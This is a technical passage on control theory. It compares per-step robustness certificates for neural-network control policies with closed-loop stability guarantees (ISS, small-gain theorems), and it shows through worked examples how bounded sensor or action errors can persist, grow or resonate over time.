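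Sontag gives a general theorem behind this repair. If a feedback stabilises a plant of this type, in which the action enters linearly, it can be redesigned to make the loop ISS with respect to actuator errors. The theorem does not extend to sensor errors. Some plants can be stabilised from every starting state with a perfect sensor, but not with a sensor that has small errors.

### Global and local guarantees

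The definition of ISS above is *global* because it allows any starting state and a disturbance of any size. Few physical plants can meet it, because tanks overflow and pumps have a maximum speed. A *local* guarantee limits the starting state, the disturbance or both.

The clipped loop has such a guarantee for plant disturbances. If W is below 1, a large deviation shrinks by at least 1 − W per step, and the lasting deviation is at most W. The guarantee holds from every starting state, so it requires a limit only on the disturbance.

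If the plant itself amplifies deviations, the starting state matters too. With a = 1.2 and the same policy, the loop is

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − clip(x(t)) + w(t).

Without disturbances, the state returns to rest from any start smaller than 5 in size. At 5 the plant adds 1 per step, which the strongest action just cancels, and beyond 5 the state grows, as it did from 6 in the earlier example. Cancelling a disturbance of up to 0.1 takes some of the action's strength, which lowers the limit to 4.5. From any start below 4.5, the deviation eventually shrinks to at most 0.125, the gain formula's value for p = 0.2. From 4.6, a constant disturbance of 0.1 can make the state grow.

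A local guarantee must therefore include the region where it holds, and the proof must show that the disturbed state stays inside it. For loops with sufficiently regular equations, stability without disturbances implies local ISS. But this does not give the size of the region, which might be far too small for the disturbances that actually act on the plant.

### Comparing two trajectories

ISS measures the distance to a rest point. Many controllers have no fixed rest point because they follow a moving course, such as a changing set-point or a robot's path. For them, the more useful comparison is between two runs of the same loop. The loop is *incrementally ISS* if

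|x(t) − x̂(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − x̂(0)|, t) + γ(largest |w(s) − ŵ(s)| at any step s before t)

for every pair of runs x and x̂, with disturbances w and ŵ. If ŵ is zero and x̂ is the intended course, this bounds how far the disturbances can drive the plant from that course.

For the scalar plant, incremental ISS holds with the same gains as ISS, because the difference between two runs satisfies the same equation as a single run, with the difference of the pushes in place of v. If a nonlinear loop has a rest point, incremental ISS implies ISS, because one of the two runs can stay at rest.

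The converse is false, and the clipped loop is again a counterexample. Let the sensor error alternate between +1 and −1, with no plant disturbance. A run that starts at 0.5 has a reading of 1.5, so the action is −1 and the state moves to −0.5. The next reading is −1.5, so the action is +1 and the state returns to 0.5. A second run with the same sensor errors starts at 0.4 and alternates between 0.4 and −0.6. Both runs satisfy the ISS bound for sensor error, but they stay 0.1 apart forever, so the effect of the starting state does not fade.

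An incremental ISS-Lyapunov function takes two states instead of one, and its value must fall when the states are far apart relative to the difference between their disturbances. Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025), in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, train a neural network to serve as this function for a discrete-time plant with unknown equations. They can only choose states and inputs and record the next state.

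The method samples the states and inputs so that every point lies within a distance h of a sample. It then trains a network to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at all samples with a margin. The difference between the two sides of each condition changes by at most L h between a sample and any point within h of it, where L combines the Lipschitz constants of the plant, the network and the comparison functions. If the margin is at least L h, the conditions hold everywhere. Basu and colleagues apply this to a scalar nonlinear plant and a DC motor.

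A Lipschitz constant is also useful in a trajectory proof, but here it describes the plant and the Lyapunov function. The proof also assumes that the state never leaves the region under study. If an engineer estimates the plant's Lipschitz constant from data, as Basu and colleagues suggest, an estimate that is too low invalidates the result.

### Systems connected in a loop

Engineers often know a bound for each part of a large system and want one for the whole. The easiest arrangement is a chain, where each part affects the next but not the one before it. The two laboratory tanks form a chain when no controller is connected. Sontag shows, by adding suitably matched Lyapunov functions, that a chain of ISS systems is ISS.

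In a loop, each part also disturbs itself through the other. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are the largest deviations of two stable systems up to some time, and that

X₁ ≤ c₁ + g₁ X₂ and X₂ ≤ c₂ + g₂ X₁.

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gains from one system to the other, and c₁ and c₂ contain the effects of the starting states and outside disturbances. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

X₁ ≤ c₁ + g₁ c₂ + g₁ g₂ X₁.

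If g₁ g₂ < 1, then X₁ ≤ (c₁ + g₁ c₂)/(1 − g₁ g₂). The bound doesn't depend on the time chosen, so it holds forever. The requirement that g₁ g₂ < 1 is the *small-gain condition*. George Zames proved the first small-gain theorem in 1966, for systems described by how they turn input signals into output signals.

Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, proved a version for nonlinear gains that also accounts for the starting states. It has two premises:

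- Each system is ISS when the other system's state and the outside disturbance both count as its disturbances.
- A deviation that passes once round the loop comes back smaller, even after a slight enlargement of each gain. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the gain functions from one system to the other, then for some class-K∞ functions ρ₁ and ρ₂, the steps s → γ₁(s) → γ₁(s) + ρ₁(γ₁(s)), followed by the same two steps with γ₂ and ρ₂, never give a result above s.

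The conclusion is that the connected system is ISS with respect to the outside disturbances.

The enlargement matters because γ₂(γ₁(s)) < s alone doesn't keep the deviation bounded under a disturbance. Suppose that a deviation s returns as s²/(1 + s). This is always less than s, but by only s/(1 + s), which is less than 1. A disturbance that adds 1 on each pass can therefore make the deviation grow without limit, much like the plant disturbance in the clipped loop. With proportional gains, g₁ g₂ < 1 is sufficient to prevent this.

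Jiang and colleagues also cover cases where the second premise holds only for some deviations. If it holds only for deviations above a certain size, the state stays bounded but may not settle to rest, and if it holds only for those below a certain size, the result is local. Their theorem is for continuous time, but Nešić and Teel, in *A Lyapunov-based small-gain theorem for hybrid ISS systems*, prove a version that includes discrete time as a special case.

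For networks of many systems, Geiselhart and Wirth collect all the gains in a matrix. They look for a set of limits, one per system, such that when every system is within its limit, the gains bound each one strictly below that limit. If the gains are proportional and their effects add, such limits exist exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix has magnitude below 1. For nonlinear gains, their algorithm finds the limits numerically. If applying the gains repeatedly also shrinks these limits to zero, the network is locally ISS.

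The small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability. In the scalar example, the loop connects the plant, with gain 1/(1−|a|), to the linear policy, with gain |k|, so the condition is |k| < 1 − |a|. (For a network policy, its Lipschitz constant could replace |k|.) With a = 0.5, the condition allows slopes k between −0.5 and 0.5, but the loop is stable for every k between −0.5 and 1.5.

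The condition misses most of the useful slopes because gains have no sign. A policy with k = 0.6 opposes deviations and one with k = −0.6 reinforces them, but their gains are equal, so a proof based on gains alone can't certify either. With a = 1, every slope between 0 and 2 stabilises the plant, but the theorem doesn't apply because the plant without its policy is not ISS.

### The two guarantees side by side

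The scalar formulas in the last row are for positive k and for p between 0 and 1.

| | Per-step action certificate | Trajectory guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The policy alone | The policy and plant in a closed loop |
| What it bounds | The change in the action | The state's distance from its rest point or intended course |
| Quantifiers | One state, or every state in a region; every sensor error up to ε | Every starting state in a region; every sequence of disturbances within the stated limits |
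| Disturbance channels | Sensor error | Whichever channels the proof includes |
| Time | One moment | Every step, without an end |
| Knowledge of the plant | None | Its equations, or limits on its behaviour such as a Lipschitz constant or a gain |
| Usual proof | Lipschitz constant, intervals or relaxation | ISS-Lyapunov function or small-gain theorem |
| Scalar plant | kε | Fading effect of the starting state, plus (kε + W)/(1 − p) |

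## How feedback changes the effect of a bounded action error

The two-ReLU policy had the same certificate on a plant that it brought to rest (a = 0.5) and on one whose state diverged (a = 1.2). The certificate alone therefore can't imply that the state stays bounded. A proof of boundedness that uses the certificate also needs a premise that excludes the second plant.

### One policy on several plants

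The linear policy's gains show how strongly the outcome depends on the plant. Fix the feedback slope at k = 0.6, so that the certificate is always η = 0.6ε, and change only the growth factor a. The gain formulas from the previous section then give:

| Growth factor a | p = a − k | Action certificate | Sensor-error gain | Plant-disturbance gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6ε | 0.75 | 1.25 |
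| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6ε | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6ε | 6 | 10 |
| 1.59 | 0.99 | 0.6ε | 60 | 100 |
| 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6ε | none, the state diverges | none, the state diverges |

If the sensor reads 1 too low at every step, every action is 0.6 too high. With a = 0.8, a fifth of each deviation remains at the next step, so the total deviation approaches 0.6 + 0.12 + 0.024 + … = 0.75. With a = 1.59, 99% of each deviation remains, and the total approaches 60. With a = 1.7, each deviation grows by 10% per step even without new errors. Starting from 0, the state reaches 0.6, 1.26 and 1.99 in the first three steps and is close to 700 after 50.

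Near the limit, the gain is very sensitive to the plant's growth factor, a. Raising a from 1.5 to 1.59, an increase of 6%, multiplies the gain by ten. An engineer who mismeasured a by that much could be wrong by a factor of ten about how much an action error affects the tank or motor, even if they knew the policy's error exactly.

This isn't peculiar to linear policies. Let π be any policy with a finite Lipschitz constant L, such as a ReLU network. Its action at x is at most |π(0)| + L|x| in size. On a scalar plant with a = L + 2 and a perfect sensor, the next state therefore has size at least

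(L + 2)|x| − L|x| − |π(0)| = 2|x| − |π(0)|.

Once |x| is larger than |π(0)|, the difference between them at least doubles at every step. So every policy with a global Lipschitz certificate fails on some scalar plant. Any growth factor above 1 + L is enough to cause failure if the state starts far enough from zero. A smaller L lowers this threshold, so a policy with a tighter certificate fails on less unstable plants.

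An engineer connects a tank controller to a tank they know something about, not to an arbitrary plant. The conclusion then depends on that knowledge, so a proof has to include it as a premise.

### Several policies on one plant

Now fix the plant at a = 1.1, so that an uncorrected deviation grows by 10% per step, and change the policy.

| Slope k | Action certificate | p = a − k | Sensor-error gain | Plant-disturbance gain |
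|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | none, the state diverges | none, the state diverges |
| 0.05 | 0.05ε | 1.05 | none, the state diverges | none, the state diverges |
| 0.11 | 0.11ε | 0.99 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.2ε | 0.9 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.6ε | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 1.1ε | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 2.0ε | −0.9 | 20 | 10 |
| 2.2 | 2.2ε | −1.1 | none, the state diverges | none, the state diverges |

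The policy with k = 0 has a perfect certificate because it always takes the same action, whatever the sensor error. But it also can't correct deviations, so a deviation of 0.01 grows past 100 within 97 steps, even with a perfect sensor and no disturbance.

Lowering the policy's slope k anywhere between 1.1 and 0.11 tightens the certificate but makes the closed loop more sensitive to sensor errors and plant disturbances. Going from k = 1.1 to k = 0.11 makes the certificate ten times tighter, but raises the sensor-error gain from 1.1 to 11 and the plant-disturbance gain from 1 to 100. The sensor-error gain rises less because a policy with a smaller slope also passes on less of the error, which partly offsets the slower recovery, whereas a plant disturbance enters at full strength regardless of the slope.

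When the slope is above 1.1, the policy overcorrects, and the state changes sign at every step. In this range, a smaller slope improves both the certificate and the closed loop. We can't tell from the certificate which side of 1.1 a policy is on, because that depends on a.

The plant also determines whether a smaller slope reduces the effect of sensor errors. For positive slopes up to a, the sensor-error gain is k/(1 − a + k), provided the loop is stable. This gain falls as k rises if a is above 1, as in the table, but rises with k if a is below 1. With a = 0.8, reducing k from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the sensor-error gain from 0.75 to 0.5, and a constant policy lowers it to zero. The same changes raise the plant-disturbance gain from 1.25 to 2.5 and then to 5. A tight certificate is therefore useful on a plant that settles by itself if sensor errors are the only concern.

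The one-square-metre tank, with a = 1, lies exactly in between. Its sensor-error gain is 1 for every slope between 0 and 1. If the engineer reduces k from 0.02 to 0.002, the certificate becomes ten times tighter and the worst lasting effect of a sensor error stays the same, but a leak of 0.1 litre per second lowers the level by 10 cm instead of 1 cm. Tests that include only sensor errors would miss this larger drop. The same mechanism may explain why *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* found worse closed-loop performance at very small Lipschitz bounds.

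### Stable plants with the wrong policy

The plants that have caused problems so far amplify deviations or at least preserve them. A loop can also diverge when the plant settles by itself and the policy is known to stabilise a plant of this kind. For example, two scalar plants with a = 0.9 and a = −0.9 both settle without control, and policies with k = 0.9 and k = −0.9, respectively, bring them to rest in one step. If the policies are swapped, p becomes 1.8 or −1.8 and both loops diverge, even though all four combinations of plant and policy have the same certificate, 0.9ε.

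Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, build a much stronger result on pairs like this. They study imitation learning, in which a program learns a policy from recordings of an expert controlling the plant. They ask how far small errors in copying the expert can drive the plant off the expert's course.

To rule out plants that are simply hard to control, they require *exponential incremental input-to-state stability*. A plant has this property if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

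|x(t+1) − x′(t+1)| ≤ C ρᵗ |x(1) − x′(1)| + C Σ ρᵗ⁻ˢ |u(s) − u′(s)|,

where the sum runs over the steps s from 1 to t. A difference in the starting state or in any action thus fades at least as fast as a fixed geometric rate. For a closed loop, u and u′ are extra actions added to the policy's own output, which is exactly how an action error enters. If no action error exceeds η, the sum limits the lasting deviation to Cη/(1 − ρ). The stable scalar loop has this property with C = 1 and ρ = |p|.

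Simchowitz and colleagues describe this as essentially the strongest form of incremental stability. Yet their Lemma 2.2 says that two plants can each have it, both alone and with their own linear policies, while neither swapped loop has it for any C and ρ. Their example has two state variables and two actions. The plants are x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t) and the policies u = Kx, with the sign of the feedback included in K. With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, they are

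A₁ = [1 + μ, c; −c, 1 − 2μ] and K₁ = [−(1 + μ), −c; c, 0]

A₂ = [−(1 − μ/4), c; 0, 1 − 2μ] and K₂ = [1 − μ/4, −c; 0, 0]

where μ is a number above 0 and up to ½, and c = 3μ/2. For μ = 0.2, this gives:

| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plant alone, A | [1.2, 0.3; −0.3, 0.6] | [−0.95, 0.3; 0, 0.6] |
| Its own policy, K | [−1.2, −0.3; 0.3, 0] | [0.95, −0.3; 0, 0] |
| Loop with its own policy | [0, 0; 0, 0.6] | [0, 0; 0, 0.6] |
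| Loop with the other policy | [2.15, 0; −0.3, 0.6] | [−2.15, 0; 0.3, 0.6] |

The eigenvalues of the two plants are at most 0.9 and 0.95 in magnitude, so both plants settle without control. Each plant's own policy removes a deviation in the first state variable in one step, but the other plant's policy makes it more than double at every step.

The second policy has a Lipschitz constant just under 1, so its certificate is slightly below ε on either plant. Suppose the sensor for the first state variable is wrong by 0.01 at a single step. The action is then wrong by 0.0095 at that step only. The resulting deviation disappears at the next step on the second plant, but on the first plant it reaches about 20 after ten more steps.

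The matrices are two-dimensional so that the learner cannot tell from the expert's recordings which plant it is controlling. When the first state variable is zero, the two plants and the two policies behave identically. If the recordings contain only such states, the learner can copy the second column of K, but it has to guess how to respond to the first state variable. Let m be its choice for the top-left entry of K. The loop then multiplies a deviation in the first variable by 1.2 + m on the first plant and by −0.95 + m on the second. Stability requires both factors to lie between −1 and 1, but they are always 2.15 apart, so no choice of m stabilises both plants. Even with the best compromise, the deviation grows in size by 7.5% per step on each plant.

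Taking no action would stabilise both plants but would not imitate the expert, whose first action is −0.3 times the second state variable.

The main theorem adds a source of initial error. Some runs begin in a separate region, where the expert's action is a nonlinear function of the state that the learner can only approximate. The expert brings the plant exactly to rest from there, while the learner leaves a small error in the first state variable. The learner's recordings give no guidance on that variable, and the feedback loop amplifies the error from then on.

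Let δ stand for the error that a good learner makes on the expert's own states, which shrinks as the number of recordings grows. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for any learner that returns a "simple" policy, some problem in the family makes the expected extra cost over H steps at least a constant times

the smaller of 1.05ᴴ δ and 1/(M L²).

A policy is simple if its average action is a smooth function of the state and its randomness is the same in every state. L is the Lipschitz constant of that average action, and M limits how fast its slope changes. At H = 100, the factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130. The second quantity caps this growth. The cap is larger when L and M are smaller, so the theorem's bound is no smaller for policies whose actions change little with their input. The bound holds however the recordings are used, including for offline reinforcement learning with a known reward.

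The 1.05ᴴ bound, however, depends on the learner not knowing the plant's equations. If the learner knew them, it could consider only policies that stabilise that plant, which would keep the extra cost within a fixed multiple of the imitation error, although the search might take a great deal of computation. For plants that may be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a worse bound, with 2ᴴ in place of 1.05ᴴ. This second bound applies to every policy, including those with memory or elaborate randomness, but the number of state variables has to grow slowly with the horizon, and the construction needs 43 of them for 100 steps.

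In simulations of the stable construction, training a network to copy the expert reduced its error on held-out recordings, but the plant strayed further in test runs. Random actions kept the plant closer to its course than any learned policy did, because the plant settles by itself and random actions do not reinforce a deviation. Policies that commit to several actions at a time also avoided exponential growth in the deviation.

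These results concern imitation error, the difference between two policies' actions at the same state. A sensor error instead changes a single policy's action by changing its reading. In both cases the plant receives an action that is slightly off, and the closed loop determines how much of the resulting deviation remains later. Lemma 2.2 doesn't involve learning, so it applies directly to a certified policy on the wrong plant. The theorem's specific rate of 1.05 per step does not carry over, because it comes from a learned policy that responds wrongly to deviations missing from its recordings, whereas a sensor error leaves the policy unchanged.

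### Measurements on robot policies

Whether a learned policy shrinks errors on its own plant is also an empirical question. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, October 2026) studies it on simulated robot arms that pick up objects, insert parts and open drawers. Many such policies use *action chunking*, choosing a block of several actions and carrying it out without using new observations. A chunked policy relies on the plant to damp small errors until the next block, whereas a policy that chooses again at every step relies on its own feedback.

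The experiment starts from a state the simulated robot has reached and adds random noise, about as large as the policy's typical action error, to the movement part of one action. It then compares this run with an undisturbed run from the same state. In the open-loop test, the simulator replays the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop test, the policy chooses a new action at every step, and both runs use the same random numbers so that only the added error can make them differ.

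Goyal fits a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between the two runs over 24 steps and averages the slope over several repetitions. In the scalar loop, this slope would be the logarithm of |p|. A state counts as stable if the fitted distance at least halves over the 24 steps, and as unstable if it at least doubles. In both cases, the slope must also be large compared with its statistical error. All other states count as unresolved.

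The open-loop test covered twelve tasks. In the recorded demonstrations, the error grew at 3% to 31% of states, depending on the task, and shrank at no more than 5.5%. The other states were unresolved. The closed-loop test needed a trained policy, which ten of the tasks had. In this test, Goyal found only 3 to 88 stable states per task, compared with hundreds that were not stable. Feedback often prevented clear growth in the error, but it almost never made a growing error clearly shrink.

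The likely reason, according to Goyal, is that the training data record what the expert does while on course but little about how to recover from a deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues use the same gap in the data in their proof.

These robots can be under control even though few of their states were classed as stable. The one-square-metre tank with k = 0.02 has p = 0.98, so a deviation still has 62% of its size after 24 steps. Goyal's criterion would class the tank as unresolved, although it has a finite gain for every kind of disturbance. Errors on the robots mostly grew in the first few steps and then levelled off. On the cube-lifting task, a fit over only 8 steps raised the share of unstable states in the demonstrations from 21% to 70%. The study also applied one random error at a time, not the worst sequence of errors, and did not test certified policies. Still, it shows that an engineer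 can't assume that a trained policy's feedback will quickly reduce an action error, even in the simulator for which the policy was trained.

### When a stable loop is not enough

The clipped tank loop tolerates sensor errors of any bounded size. However, tiny sensor errors can make some nonlinear loops diverge, even if the policy has a good certificate and the loop returns to rest quickly from every starting state without sensor errors.

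Teel and Hespanha (2004), in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*, give a discrete-time loop with two state variables:

x₁(t+1) = h(x₁(t) x₂(t)) x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = w(t)

The function h is continuous, its absolute value never exceeds 2, and it satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 2. One example is twice the clipping function from the earlier tank example. Without a disturbance, x₂ is zero after one step and x₁ is zero after two, from any starting state.

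A small change turns the disturbance into a sensor error. Let the plant's second equation be x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t), and let the policy be u = −y₂, where y₂ = x₂ + d is the reading of x₂ and d is the sensor error. The closed loop then has x₂(t+1) = −d(t). The policy's Lipschitz constant is 1, so if |d| ≤ ε, the action error is at most ε in every state.

If ε = 0.001 and the state starts at x₁ = 500 and x₂ = 0.002, the product of x₁ and x₂ is 1. With sensor errors of −0.001, −0.0005, −0.00025 and so on, x₂ halves at every step. The product stays at 1, h stays at 2, and x₁ doubles to 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, so the state goes to infinity even though the sensor errors shrink to zero.

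The certificate holds throughout, and with a perfect sensor this policy would have brought the plant to rest in two steps. But h makes the plant more sensitive to x₂ when x₁ is larger, so even a very small error matters when the state is far from rest. With ε = 0.001, the state stays bounded from every start with |x₁| below 250. A smaller ε enlarges this region but never makes it cover all states.

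An engineer could respond by looking for a better policy, but for some plants no policy of the usual kind will do. The control theorist Randy Freeman proved this in 1995 with a plant in continuous time. Its equations are simplest as Sanfelice and Teel, in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, rewrite them. The state x is a point in the plane. Rotating it clockwise about the origin by an angle of |x|² radians gives new coordinates η₁ and η₂, in which the plant is

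dη₁/dt = −η₁

dη₂/dt = |η|² η₂ + u.

The first coordinate settles without control, but the second grows at an increasing rate unless the action opposes it. With a perfect sensor, the policy u = −(|η|² + 1) η₂ gives dη₂/dt = −η₂, and the state returns to rest from any starting point.

To compute η₂, however, the policy must rotate its reading by an angle that depends on the distance from the origin. At a distance r, an error of ε in the measured distance changes this angle by about 2rε. When r reaches π/(2ε), the angle is off by half a turn, so a state with a large positive η₂ can look like one with a large negative η₂. For ε = 0.01, this happens at r ≈ 157.

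No other continuous policy avoids the problem. Suppose the true state has η₁ = 0 and η₂ = r. Since η₁ stays at zero, a policy that brings the plant to rest with a perfect sensor must decrease η₂ at every such point, which requires u to be below −r³. Similarly, u must be above r³ at the opposite point, where η₂ is −r. If r is at least π/(2ε), the readings within ε of the true state include one that looks like the first point and another that looks like a point on the opposite side. Because the policy is continuous, some reading between them produces u = 0. An adversary who keeps supplying such readings keeps u at zero, so the plant follows dη₂/dt = η₂³ and reaches infinity after a time of 1/(2r²).

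Freeman's theorem says that for some plants, though not necessarily most, no policy that is continuous, time-invariant and memoryless can guarantee global stability under small sensor errors. Such policies include an ordinary neural network that maps the current state continuously to an action. The theorem doesn't rule out guarantees that hold only for a bounded set of starting states. Sanfelice and Teel point out that if a continuous plant and policy are stable without errors, every such set has some error size below which the state stays bounded. The theorem may therefore not matter to an engineer who can keep the plant within a known region.

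Policies outside this class can do better. *Input-to-state stability with respect to measurement disturbances for one-dimensional systems* (1999) considers plants with one state variable in which the action enters linearly. If some continuous policy stabilises such a plant, a continuous, time-periodic policy can make the loop ISS with respect to sensor errors. Time-invariant policies can't always do this.

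For Freeman's plant, Sanfelice and Teel designed a controller with memory. It uses only the measured distance from the origin, which a sensor error changes by at most ε, and doesn't estimate the direction of η₂. It pushes in one direction with a force that grows with the measured distance. If that distance doubles, the direction was probably wrong, and the controller reverses it. The resulting bound on the state has the ISS form, apart from a remainder that the engineer can make as small as desired, and the design doesn't require a known limit on the sensor error. Near the point where the controller reverses, an arbitrarily small change in the reading can reverse a strong push. The controller therefore has a trajectory guarantee but no small bound on the change in its action.

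## How bounded action errors add up over time

The plants of Teel and Hespanha and of Freeman fail because of unusual nonlinearities. Ordinary plants can also turn small action errors into a large deviation, depending on how the errors combine over successive steps. Errors can persist, grow, recur in time with the loop's oscillation, or push the state to where the actuator can't bring it back.

### Errors that persist

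Engineers call a plant with a = 1 an integrator because it adds each new deviation to all the earlier ones. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, uses an integrator as an example of a system that turns a bounded input into an unbounded output, since a constant input makes the output rise steadily.

Many mechanical plants integrate twice, because force changes velocity and velocity changes position. If a controller keeps pushing a frictionless 1 kg cart with 0.1 newton too much force and nothing corrects the error, the cart is 0.8 m off course after 4 seconds and 80 m off after 40 seconds.

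Feedback can stop the ramp, but it can't remove the effect of a biased sensor. Suppose the level sensor in the one-square-metre tank always reads ε too low. With a slope k between 0 and 1, the level follows

x(t) = ε (1 − (1−k)ᵗ),

which approaches ε whatever k is, because the level rises until the reading matches the set-point. The slope only determines how quickly this happens. For ε = 1 cm:

| Slope k | Action certificate per step | Lasting deviation | Time to reach half of it | Time to reach 90% of it |
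|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 cm | 1 cm | 1.2 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| 0.01 | 0.01 cm | 1 cm | 2.3 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 0.002 | 0.002 cm | 1 cm | 11.6 minutes | 38 minutes |

Halving k halves the action error at each step, but the loop then takes twice as long to correct a deviation, so twice as many errors accumulate. Roughly, errors of size kε add up over 1/k steps, for a total of ε.

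The smaller slope therefore looks better in a short test. After five minutes, the level is 0.95 cm too high with k = 0.02 and only 0.26 cm too high with k = 0.002, although both errors eventually settle at 1 cm. Integral action, which Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren used to remove the effect of a leak, doesn't correct this error either. It adds up the measured errors, so it also drives the sensor reading to the set-point and leaves the true level wrong.

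### Errors that grow

To see what happens when the loop also multiplies earlier errors, compare two runs from the same starting state, one with disturbances and one without. Let e(t) be the distance between them at step t. Suppose that the loop multiplies any separation by at most ℓ in one step, and that the disturbances at one step add at most δ. Then

e(t+1) ≤ ℓ e(t) + δ.

Since e(0) = 0, this gives e(1) ≤ δ, then e(2) ≤ ℓδ + δ, and after T steps

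e(T) ≤ δ (1 + ℓ + ℓ² + … + ℓᵀ⁻¹).

Multiplying the sum in brackets by ℓ and subtracting the original sum leaves ℓᵀ − 1. The sum is therefore (ℓᵀ − 1)/(ℓ − 1) if ℓ ≠ 1, and T if ℓ = 1.

| Steps | ℓ = 0.95 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13δ | 20δ | 33δ |
| 50 | 18δ | 50δ | 209δ |
| 200 | 20δ | 200δ | 346,000δ |

The bound never exceeds 20δ when ℓ = 0.95, however long the run, but it grows without limit when ℓ = 1.05. The two bounds differ by less than a factor of three after 20 steps and by a factor of about 17,000 after 200.

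The same sum appears in model-based reinforcement learning, where a learned model of the plant predicts many steps ahead by taking each prediction as its next input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the error after n steps using the one-step error and the Lipschitz constant of the step from one state to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the growth as roughly ε Lᴴ/(L−1), where ε is the model's one-step error, L the Lipschitz constant and H the number of steps. This form applies when L is above 1. The book gives this growth as the reason many practical methods predict only a few steps ahead.

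The 2018 bound assumes a fixed sequence of actions, so only the plant determines whether separations grow or shrink. In a closed loop, the policy responds to the deviation, so ℓ has to describe the plant and policy together. For the scalar loop, ℓ = |a − k|. An engineer who knows only the two Lipschitz constants has to use |a| + |k|, because the plant and policy might reinforce each other. For the tank with k = 0.02, this gives 1.02 instead of 0.98. With δ = 0.02 cm, the bound after 200 steps is then 51 cm, although the level can stray by at most 0.98 cm.

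A single worst-case ℓ can also be too pessimistic if the loop amplifies separations in some states and shrinks them in others. Suppose the loop alternately multiplies separations by 1.2 and 0.7. Over two steps, a separation shrinks to 84% of its size, and the accumulated error never exceeds 14δ. But using ℓ = 1.2 at every step gives a bound of about 3 × 10¹⁶ δ after 200 steps, so a huge bound doesn't prove that the loop fails.

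*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) and Simchowitz and colleagues both point out that errors in imitation learning accumulate more slowly when actions are discrete than when they are continuous. If a learner with discrete actions chooses wrongly with probability at most μ at each step on the expert's course, it leaves that course within T steps with probability at most Tμ. It then loses at most T steps' worth of reward, so the expected loss is at most μT². For μ = 0.0001 and T = 200, that is 4 steps' worth. A continuous action almost never exactly matches the expert's, so counting wrong actions gives no useful bound. The error can then grow geometrically, as in Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound, which grows by a factor of 1.05 per step.

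### Errors in time with the loop

So far, the worst error has been a constant one. A loop that oscillates responds much more strongly to errors that change sign at the right moments. Take the loop

x(t+2) = 1.400 x(t+1) − 0.980 x(t) + d(t), with |d(t)| ≤ 1.

Consider the closed loop x(t+2) = 1.4 x(t+1) − 0.98 x(t) + w(t), where w(t) is the action error. One way to obtain it is to control the plant x(t+2) = 1.4 x(t+1) + 0.02 x(t) + u(t) with the policy u = −y, which acts on a sensor reading y that is one step old. The policy's Lipschitz constant is 1, so a sensor error of at most 1 causes an action error of at most 1. The policy reverses the sign of the sensor error, but this doesn't change the worst case because the errors can have either sign.

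Start from rest and apply an error of 1 at a single step. From two steps later, the state takes the values

1, 1.4, 0.98, 0, −0.96, −1.34, −0.94, 0, …

Each group of four values is the previous group multiplied by −0.9604. The state therefore oscillates once every eight steps, and the oscillation shrinks by about 1% per step. The loop's *poles*, the roots of z² = 1.4z − 0.98, have a magnitude of 0.99 and an angle of 45 degrees, an eighth of a full turn.

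This sequence is the loop's *impulse response*, written h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on. Because the loop is linear, the effects of different errors simply add, and the state at any time is

h(0) × (latest error that has taken effect) + h(1) × (the one before) + h(2) × (the one before that) + …

If every error is 1, the positive and negative groups largely cancel. The values in the first group add up to 3.38, so the total is

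3.38 × (1 − 0.9604 + 0.9604² − …) = 3.38/1.9604 ≈ 1.72.

An adversary can instead give each error the same sign as the value of h that multiplies it. All the terms are then positive, and the total approaches

3.38 × (1 + 0.9604 + 0.9604² + …) = 3.38/0.0396 ≈ 85.

(For poles of size exactly 0.99, it is about 86.) No error sequence within the limit can produce a larger deviation, because each term is already as large as possible. The worst deviation per unit of error is therefore the sum of the absolute values of the impulse response. Dahleh and colleagues prove that this sum is the smallest valid gain for any stable linear system with one input and one output.

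| Sensor error, at most 1 in size | Deviation |
|---|---|
| Constant | settles at 1.72, after briefly reaching 3.38 |
| Independent and uniformly random | typically about 4, and about 20 at most in a million steps |
| Sine wave with a period of 8 steps | up to 71 |
| Worst sequence | up to 85 |

The random figures are estimates from a normal approximation. Stanford's *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008), a short course note, constructs the worst sequence by reversing the impulse response in time and keeping only the signs. In this loop, the sequence alternates between roughly four steps of +1 and four steps of −1, and it brings the state to 90% of the limit within about 230 steps.

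According to the note, a constant error is the worst one when the impulse response never changes sign. The scalar loop has this property if p = a − k is positive. But with a = 1.1 and k = 2, p is −0.9, so a constant sensor error of 1 shifts the state by only 1.05, while an error that alternates between +1 and −1 moves it by up to 20.

The per-step action certificate does not distinguish between these sequences. With a linear policy, an error of size 1 changes the action by the same amount whatever its sign, so the constant error and the worst sequence in the table produce equally large action errors at every step. An attack that maximises the action change at each step separately could therefore produce either one. To find the worst sequence, the attacker needs to know how the closed loop responds over time.

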